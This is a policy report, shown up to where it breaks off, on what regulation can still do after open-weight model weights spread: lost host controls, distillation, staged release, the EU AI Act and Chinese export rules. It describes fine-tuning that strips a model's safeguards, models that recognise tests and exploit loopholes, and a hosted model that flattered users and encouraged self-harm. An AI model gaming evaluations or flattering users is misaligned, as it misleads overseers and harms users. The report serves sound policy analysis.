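# What AI Regulation Can Still Achieve After Capable Model Weights Have Spread

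## What is lost and what remains once weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. For most of the best-known chatbots, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access to the model. Many AI rules depend on that arrangement, because they place requirements on the developer and assume that it can meet them. With an open-weight model, this assumption fails soon after release, because other people have copied the weights and neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies.

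Once a model's weights are public, regulators can still set rules for the businesses and people who use it, make someone pay for the damage, control the computers that run it, or strengthen whatever it might be used to attack. None of these measures will stop every user, but a rule can still be useful if it reduces harm, delays it, or gets the victims compensated.

### What is in the file

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, the weights. The program cuts the user's text into pieces, turns the pieces into numbers and combines these with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Image generators also consist of a program and weights, though they do different arithmetic.

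During training, which takes weeks or months, the developer's computers set the model's weights by repeatedly comparing its predictions with real text and adjusting the weights towards values that would have predicted the text better. Running the finished model is called inference, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking permission. They can also train it further on their own examples, using far fewer than the developer did, to adapt it to Swahili, tax law or fraud. In this report, a modifier is a person or company that does this further training.

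A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, someone sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model acquires much of the first one's ability at far lower cost. An ordinary paid account can be enough for this, so keeping the weights secret slows the spread of a model's abilities but probably does not stop it. Some people want more distillation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the leading American labs sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers.

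People often loosely call these models "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Whether a model meets that definition hardly matters for misuse, since running or altering it requires only the weights.

### The powers that end with the download

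People use a hosted model through a website or an API, a channel by which other software sends it requests. Every request passes through the host's computers, and all the host's powers come from that. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these powers: the host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut users off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host has none of these powers over a downloaded copy.

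Developers can no longer monitor requests, because the requests never leave the user's machine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the developer can no longer see patterns of abuse or trace a harmful output back to a source. This admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. Developers also lose the ability to check customers' identities and to ban users, since there is no account to close.

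Many hosts also run filters, separate programs that screen questions and answers for signs of misuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but the user can leave them switched off. Similarly, when a host fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

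OpenAI can withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has released. In April 2025, it updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, was being downloaded more than three million times a month. Taking down OpenAI's own download page would have made the model harder to find, but existing copies would have kept working.

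Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safeguard remains after release because it is part of the weights. But further training can remove it, and people who modify a model for innocent purposes sometimes weaken it by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them burdensome. The removal only has to be done once. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip a model and post the result, and ordinary users who could never have done it themselves then download the stripped version. The original model's safety test results do not apply to that version.

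This comparison makes hosted models look slightly safer than they are. Users often trick them into answering forbidden questions, and researchers have removed a hosted model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A host also sees only the conversation and often knows little about what the customer does with the answer. But a host can still notice misuse and respond by closing the account, fixing the vulnerability or shutting down the model, and a developer gives up that ability by publishing the weights.

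### How far the weights have spread

Four Chinese families dominate open-weight models: Qwen from the retail and cloud group Alibaba, Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.AI, and DeepSeek from the company of the same name. Mistral, in Paris, is the main European developer. In the United States, Nvidia and Meta publish weights, and Amazon joined them in December 2026 with Ergo. The best open models reach the benchmark scores of the leading closed models two to five months later, according to the autumn report from Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository for models. The report is summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

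Download counts for open models are very large but don't agree well, and each covers a different set of models and sites. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, up from 339 million a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of them, and Qwen alone for 942 million. In August, Hugging Face used a broader count and reported 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for 2026 alone, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* noted the discrepancy. China's industry ministry counts over 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) in the state newspaper People's Daily (人民日报).

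In the data that Lambert and Brand use, a download is any request to the server that holds the file, so none of these figures is a count of people. An automated test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. Most of the traffic is also for very small models. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures. The biggest Chinese releases of 2026 have between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. Download totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people hold a model that could do serious damage.

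Weights can be hard to recall even if there are far fewer copies than the download count suggests. Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed about 410,000 downloads soon afterwards. If 99% of those downloads were automated, about 4,000 copies would remain, and nobody has a list of where they are.

One of Hugging Face's tables lists 134,553 modified versions of Qwen. About 94,000 are adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without replacing it. Another 29,000 or so are models that someone has trained further, and most of the rest are quantized, meaning the weights are stored less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The total has since passed 170,000. It was growing by 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation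 Research quotes. Nobody has sorted the harmless versions from the rest, but Casper and colleagues put the number of open text models trained specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands.

### From the file to the harm

Downloaded weights cause harm only after several further steps, usually taken by different people, and the law can address each step.

| Step | What happens | Whom a rule can reach |
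|---|---|---|
| Repository | A site stores the file and serves it to anyone who asks | The site, and the search engines that lead people to it |
| Modifier | Someone trains the model further or shrinks it, and perhaps posts the result | The modifier, if anyone can identify them |
| Computer | The model runs on a machine that the user owns or rents | Cloud providers, chip sellers, owners of large computing centres |
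| Application | Someone builds the model into an app, a website or a company's systems | The deployer, meaning whoever puts the model to use, along with app stores and payment firms |
| User | A person gives the model a task | The user |
| Act | The user publishes a picture, sends a message, breaks into a network or orders materials | The user again, and the businesses that the act depends on, such as social networks, banks and laboratory suppliers |
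| Victim | The harm lands, or a defence stops it | Whoever has a duty to protect, repair or compensate, such as software makers, platforms and insurers |

The original developer is not in the table because, once the weights are public, it has no more control over the model than anyone else. Regulators can still fine the developer for what it did or set conditions on its next model.

Some harms pass through more of these steps than others. Someone who uses a phone app to fake a nude picture of a colleague depends on nearly all of them: a repository supplied the model, a modifier probably adapted it, a deployer built the app and rented computers for it, an app store listed it, a payment firm processed the payment and a social network carried the picture. Businesses run most of those steps, and regulators can find and penalize them. A competent programmer who already has the model file and a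 powerful enough computer needs none of these businesses. Only the user, the act and the victim remain, so a rule about app stores would not affect that person.

When a model has passed through a long chain of modification and reposting, often in several countries, it is also hard to say who should answer for the result. Casper and colleagues identify this as one difference between open-weight models and closed ones, which tend to have one developer in charge throughout. The table lists seven places to intervene, but at each of them a defendant can blame someone else.

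### Costs, and the risk that a release adds

The best models are getting more expensive to make, while any fixed level of ability is getting cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes developers who keep training larger models and have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Only a few companies can compete at that level, which is convenient for regulators. Mozilla tracked the price of using the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and found that it fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold every year. The fall is not perfectly steady (DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026), and the price of using a model differs from the cost of training one, but better chips, better methods and distillation lower both.

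A rule that applies only to the largest training runs will catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, but may miss it a few years later, when a smaller company can produce it with a run below the limit. Toh and Jain accept the amount of computing as a rough first test of which models need control, but warn that its link with ability changes as methods improve. Control over who can train a model of a given standard seems to weaken over time.

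The argument also depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a new open model writes excellent scam emails but ten free models already do, its marginal risk is close to zero, however much damage scams do. Tse and colleagues criticize most evaluations of open models for not making this comparison systematically. They add that the comparison should use the model as a skilled person could modify it, which may be much more dangerous than the model as released.

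Judging each release by its marginal risk can hide growth in the total risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If twenty successive releases each raise the total risk by 5%, every one of them looks tolerable, but the total grows to more than two and a half times its starting level. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

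The same reasoning also limits what regulation can achieve after release. If a court orders a repository to delete a model, harm falls only to the extent that the model enables more harm than the next best one its users can get. That difference may be small when several near-equivalent model families are available.

### A yardstick

A law can greatly reduce harm without stopping everyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people would use an open image generator to make abusive pictures, and nine in ten give up once the law makes this harder, partly by getting the apps removed from stores. Harm falls by about 90% if the 1,000 who carry on are no more prolific than those who quit, and by 75% if each of them makes three times as many pictures.

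Suppose that 20 people could each use an open model to attempt a catastrophe, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64%. If 18 of the 20 were stopped, it would drop to about 10%. That is nearly as large a proportional reduction as the one for the pictures, but a 10% chance of catastrophe is still terrible.

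But the obstacle has to stop those 18. If it stops a million people outside the 20, the chance stays at 64%. Obstacles that are only a nuisance mostly deter people who are not very committed, and there is no particular reason to expect many of them among the 20. Delaying the 20 can still help if somebody uses the time to improve defences. If all 20 have to wait a year, and each one's chance of success meanwhile falls from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 64% to about 40%.

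## The case for acting before the next release

A government that wants to keep a model away from 20 would-be attackers has to deal with only one company before the weights are published, but has to find all 20 attackers afterwards. Some people therefore think that regulators can do little about weights already in circulation and should concentrate on keeping the weights of the next, more dangerous model from spreading. This policy is called nonproliferation, a term from arms control for keeping a dangerous capability from most people who might want it.

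Acting before the next release is appealing because of marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond what is already available. The first freely available model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would add a great deal of risk, and every month without one is worth something. People disagree about how many months a government can delay such a model and what that would require.

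### Chips, theft and testing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three controls for AI, modelled on those that governments already place on fissile material and chemical weapon ingredients. Governments would track high-end chips, by monitoring shipments and stocks and by using chips that can report their location, so that smugglers cannot supply terrorists or small pariah states. Developers would guard the weights of their most advanced models against theft. AI companies would also run safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens.

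The nonproliferation measures are aimed at terrorists, not the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. Every government has reason to fear terrorists, so rivals could conceivably cooperate to some extent.

The plan has a gap for open-weight models. Protecting weights from theft doesn't stop a developer from publishing them, and once they are public, further training can remove the safeguards. So two of the three measures work well only for models that stay closed, and someone still has to decide which models those should be. The third measure, chip controls, doesn't depend on that decision because it limits who can train the next model.

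Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed banning open weights as a category in a statement of July 2026. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argued that such a ban would not stop the people he fears, because they are unlikely to be running legitimate US businesses. He instead called for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing.

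Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He acknowledges that this could happen whether or not anyone publishes the weights. A model trained in secret for the Chinese army might be the worst case. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, because distillation lets Chinese companies come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need. Both measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Critics had already accused the company of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business, which Amodei denied.

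Only the testing proposal directly addresses the misuse of freely available models. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants to use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous, rather than write an assumption about it into law.

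A useful test of an open model has to include an attack in which the testers strip out the safeguards and train the model further on hacking or biology. In a framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, Tse and colleagues treat such a test as a necessary step before release. They also warn that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test, so a pass is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei's statement leaves open what should happen to a model that fails.

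### Releasing a model in stages

Tse and colleagues do answer that question. Their framework, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has done what it can:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights in full, with documentation, and watches for reports of trouble. To qualify, a model must be acceptably safe even in the versions that other people strip or retrain.
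- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or staggers access. It might admit only vetted researchers, or offer the model as a hosted service while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until a fresh evaluation clears the model.

They set a lower threshold for danger than they would for a hosted model, because the developer can't take the weights back after release. The threshold also depends on how well society can absorb an attack, so a model can become too dangerous, or stop being too dangerous, even if its weights don't change.

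That makes it quite possible for a green model to turn red after release. The framework offers little for this case. Since nobody can reverse the release, it relies on the wider "ecosystem" to respond. Repositories and deployers would check who their customers are and monitor use, and developers would watch publicly hosted variants and share warnings. In practice this passes the problem to businesses that had no say in the release, and someone who already has the weights can avoid all of them.

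Z.AI had tried a staged release a few months earlier. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and on 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws. Selected security partners would get access in controlled settings during the delay, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, the model scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.AI released the weights three weeks after the announcement. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

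Z.AI helped defenders by publishing a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and by offering to scan other projects for their maintainers. But its vetting requirement lasted only a few weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the permanent arrangement at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

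The delay was also voluntary. Z.AI wrote the announcement, chose the partners, set the length of the delay and later helped write the framework that cites the case as an example. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They warn that, if companies decide for themselves, one developer can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equal after minimal testing. If Z.AI held a model for six months and a competitor released an equally capable one after two, defenders would get two months.

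### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make a model that is safer if its weights spread. The most promising method is to filter hazardous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data. This is meant to keep the model from learning the material at all, whereas ordinary safety training teaches it to refuse but leaves the knowledge available to anyone who removes the refusals.

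The studies that Tse and colleagues review found that filtered models resist malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" something have been much less successful. Researchers have broken leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Filtering has limits, though. A user can give the model the missing information by pasting in a paper or connecting it to a search tool, and a capable model can reason about what it reads. A determined group could also collect the missing material and train the model on it, although that takes more expertise than removing a model's refusals. Nobody has yet established which training texts produce which abilities, or how to identify those texts reliably in a very large collection.

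Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at writing software. But finding security flaws takes similar skills to fixing them, and customers want models that can do it. Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to be better at finding flaws.

Some researchers are trying to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model, so that the developer could publish the rest without it. Amodei mentions work on this by Anthropic and AE Studio as one reason not to assume that open models must be unsafe. Tse and colleagues note that experiments have so far shown the method working only at small scale.

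### How long can anyone hold a capability back?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner says most arguments for nonproliferation confuse the frontier, meaning the best model at any given time, with a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can watch the few organisations that can afford to build frontier models. But preventing terrorist misuse means blocking a fixed capability, and the number of people a government has to watch grows as that capability gets cheaper.

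Suppose that the first model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After three years it is about $37 million, and after six about $1.4 million. At first, a regulator would need to watch only the few organizations that could afford to train the model. Six years later, it would have to watch thousands of companies and universities, and quite a few individuals. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective as the number of people to monitor grew.

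Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, make a related objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They argue that a policy that relies on one chokepoint is brittle because a single discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it. The damage, they add, would be worse if governments had neglected other defences.

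They also expect the demands to escalate. To keep a capability scarce, they argue, a government would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They challenge supporters to say where the restrictions would stop. Amodei's proposals have a fairly clear stopping point on open weights, since he rejects banning them as a category. The objection applies more strongly to Hendrycks and colleagues if, as Toner reads them, they want to keep a given capability from terrorists indefinitely.

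A supporter can reply by dropping "indefinitely". Toner herself favours limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, because they leave more time to prepare, and she suspects that many people who say "nonproliferation" mean a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time if done well, but they think nonproliferation can delay the spread by a few months at most. So there is less disagreement about the next release than the titles suggest, but a good deal about whether controls should continue once the capability has become cheap.

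The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a new hacking ability, once freely available, leads to ten serious break-ins a month until defenders adapt, which takes them a year. If they start adapting when a closed model first shows the ability, and an open model with the same ability appears four months later, they face eight months of attacks and 80 break-ins. Holding the open model back for another two months cuts that to 60. But if they start only when the open model appears, they suffer 120 break-ins either way, and the delay only postpones them.

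Four months is a realistic starting estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.AI's previous open model, GLM-5.2, had cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6. If GLM-5.3 was about as far behind, its three-week hold lengthened that lag by less than a fifth. The gain was small, but so was the burden on Z.AI, and the partners were working with the same model that attackers would soon have.

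### Would fewer open models make people safer?

This case assumes that keeping a capable model closed reduces risk, which many technology companies dispute. On 24 July 2026 they published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes its main passages in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories argue that outsiders may be unable to detect when a closed model fails, that closed models can be stolen, and that dependence on a few providers creates single points of failure. They say open weights let a broad community look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation.

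Many of the signatories have money at stake, as Anthropic does on the other side. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, and Amazon rents them computers. But the signatories have some evidence that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's models took part in a break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate because safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. A defender with only hosted models would not have had that help.

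Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and can strengthen competition, but he disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Biology worries him most, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. The Hugging Face investigation does not resolve this concern, since a security team can patch a server the same afternoon, but there is no comparably fast way to protect people from a virus. On this point, the case for holding models back looks much stronger for biology than for most hacking, and a single rule for "dangerous models" would treat the two alike.

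The letter is also mainly about whether open weights are good in general. A person can believe they are and still want someone to test the next model before its weights are released.

### What China would have to do

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models and could ignore an American testing law, so the law would miss many of the releases it was meant to cover. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would be a victim too. Washington can restrict chips and pursue distillers without Beijing's consent, but those measures only delay or weaken the next Chinese model, and its developer could still publish it.

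Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has the means to stop a release, and infers that officials did not consider models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials may also feel they have time. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, any new danger will probably appear in American models first, and Beijing can block the next Chinese release after seeing what happened. Webster thinks a demonstration that a model had helped someone build a new pathogen might persuade officials to act, though they might require data filtering or stronger refusals instead of a ban.

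China benefits from open weights and would be reluctant to give them up. Cheung and Wang (2026) describe them in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* as partly a response to the chip shortage, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them. Chinese banks, ministries and military users can also run the models offline without depending on a foreign supplier. Even so, Chinese scholars have been proposing limits. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested in May 2026 that developers should only have to file a notice for basic models, that frontier models should be subject to export controls and a security assessment, and that models bearing on national security should in principle not be published.

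The government's own draft, released on 16 October, would restrict publication much less. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries, would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Models with more than 2 trillion weights would face restrictions, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). But technology that is already public would be exempt, and developers who want to publish something new would get an automatic licence, more or less on application, according to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), which draws on the commerce ministry's explanation. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export.

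A transfer to one known customer could need a proper review, while a release to everybody gets a licence on request. This is close to the opposite of what anyone worried about irreversible spread would want. The size threshold is also an awkward measure of danger. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, less than a sixth of the threshold, although a separate restriction on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery might cover some of what it does.

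Still, the draft gives officials a way to intervene. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it was published, pending the final rules. Public comment ran until 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Nothing suggests that officials tried to stop them. But a government that already receives registrations can later refuse some of them, and in July the commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

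Beijing and Washington have some common ground. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft would also ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The ministry says this is because non-state actors might get hold of it, a fear Hendrycks and colleagues share. So far Beijing has proposed an outright ban only for such specialised tools, and the final wording will determine how far it covers general-purpose models that can write good malware.

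## The case for regulating deployment and use

Regulators can enforce rules against a hospital that uses an open-weight model because it has an address, a management and a licence it could lose, none of which a model file has. Many supporters of open weights therefore want the law to govern how people use a model and to restrict its publication only in extreme cases. Rules on use also work for models already in circulation, including Chinese models that an American testing law would not cover.

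### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that model developers, repositories and those who build products on a model should each answer for their own choices, and users for deliberate misuse. When one company trains a model, hosts it and sells access, it makes nearly all the important choices. Publishing the weights divides those choices among several parties. The developer still decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. A repository decides what checks to run on uploaded files and what to tell people about a model's origin. Whoever builds a product on the model decides which data and tools it can reach and which actions need a person's approval.

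Suppose an AI agent that maintains a website proposes to delete an article. The website's software determines whether the agent has permission, whether anyone can restore the article and whether there is a record. Those settings work the same way with any model, including one whose safeguards somebody has removed, so a rule about permissions and records can reduce harm from weights that nobody can recall. Such a rule helps much less when the harm comes from what the model writes, such as instructions for growing a virus, because a person can follow them without using the software that the rule covers.

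Buytaert once thought software needed a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but he changed his mind because the FDA approves drugs for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He now prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

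Legal scholars have made similar arguments. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that once weights are "in the wild" it is impractical to hold the developer to some duties, and the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues on economic grounds that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent misuse most cheaply. He thinks this is often the firm that provides access, because it can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. His argument fits hosted models best. It also covers a cloud company that runs an open model for its customers, but not a person who runs the model at home.

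Microsoft's July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes prohibition and prefers "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm to be demonstrated is tolerable for harms like an unfairly refused loan, but not for harms as severe as an epidemic.

Buytaert makes an exception for such cases. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move the release to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, though he expects one eventually. He is closer to Amodei on the worst harms than their public disagreement suggests. Özcan and colleagues also treat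 rules on use as one of several measures, along with safeguards and spending on resilience.

### What European law asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act divides duties among these businesses in more detail than most laws do. It distinguishes a model, which can do many things, from a system, a product built on a model. Whoever puts either on the market under their own name is its provider.

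The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the provider of a general-purpose model must have: technical documentation for regulators, information for businesses that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, a public summary of the training content and, for foreign companies, a representative in the EU. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence need only two of these, the copyright policy and the training summary.

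This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then test for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents, and protect the model against theft, although protection against theft achieves little once the weights are public.

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July 2025 on how it will apply these rules. They don't bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a repository counts as putting it on the market, and the provider is the developer, wherever the developer is based, rather than the repository. A licence does not count as open-source if it bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

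A developer outside Europe can also clearly exclude the EU from its model's distribution. If a company builds the model into a European product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and has to document a training process it never saw.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A restriction could stop European businesses from selling products built on an open model, but it would not remove existing copies.

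### When a modifier takes on duties

The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A modifier who cannot determine or estimate that figure instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. Even above the threshold, the documentation need only cover the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

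Few companies will come near the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so using a third of the original compute on the same model takes about a third of the original data. Suppose the developer used 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and a modifier trains the model on 50 million tokens of medical notes three times over. The modifier would use about 0.001% of the original compute and would need some 33,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

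The Commission set the threshold high to spare ordinary businesses, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so someone who does it and posts the result will normally stay far below the threshold. The guidelines give the Commission some room to act anyway, because they call the one-third test "indicative" and say that a significant change in systemic risk can also make a modifier the provider. The Commission would have to argue this case by case, sometimes against a person it can't identify.

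A modifier can also take on duties by changing what a system is for, regardless of the amount of computing involved. The uses that the law treats as high-risk include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under *Article 25*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, anyone who repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of that high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that this rule is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because its intended purpose is often difficult to discern.

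### Rules on the service, whatever the model

China's main chatbot rules apply to public services, so they can be applied even when model weights are free to download. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, services have also had to visibly label AI-generated content that could mislead people and add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Social platforms must check for these labels. A company that downloads Qwen and opens a public chatbot has to follow these rules, but a laboratory that uses the same weights only for internal research falls outside the 2023 measures.

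Webster describes China's rules for domestically hosted AI services as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. He thinks officials are probably right not to fear that open models will help dissidents. A dissident could run one privately, but would have to pass several layers of identity checks to reach a large audience. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. China can be relaxed about people having the weights partly because it monitors the places where they would publish what the models produce. A democracy could not copy this approach without accepting similar surveillance, and the approach would do little to stop a hacker who doesn't want an audience.

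Older laws for particular industries also apply no matter which model a company uses. In Europe, software intended to diagnose patients or guide their treatment can count as a medical device, and its maker then needs evidence that it is safe. American lenders must give rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. A bank that cannot work out why its model rejected someone will struggle to comply, whether it downloaded the model or paid for it.

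The AI Act relies on some of this existing law. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance counts as meeting the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. The bank doesn't have to do the same work twice, and its supervisor already knows it.

### A clinic's triage tool

Suppose a small software company downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on past cases and sells it to a clinic that takes emergency patients. The model reads descriptions of symptoms and ranks patients in the order they should see a doctor.

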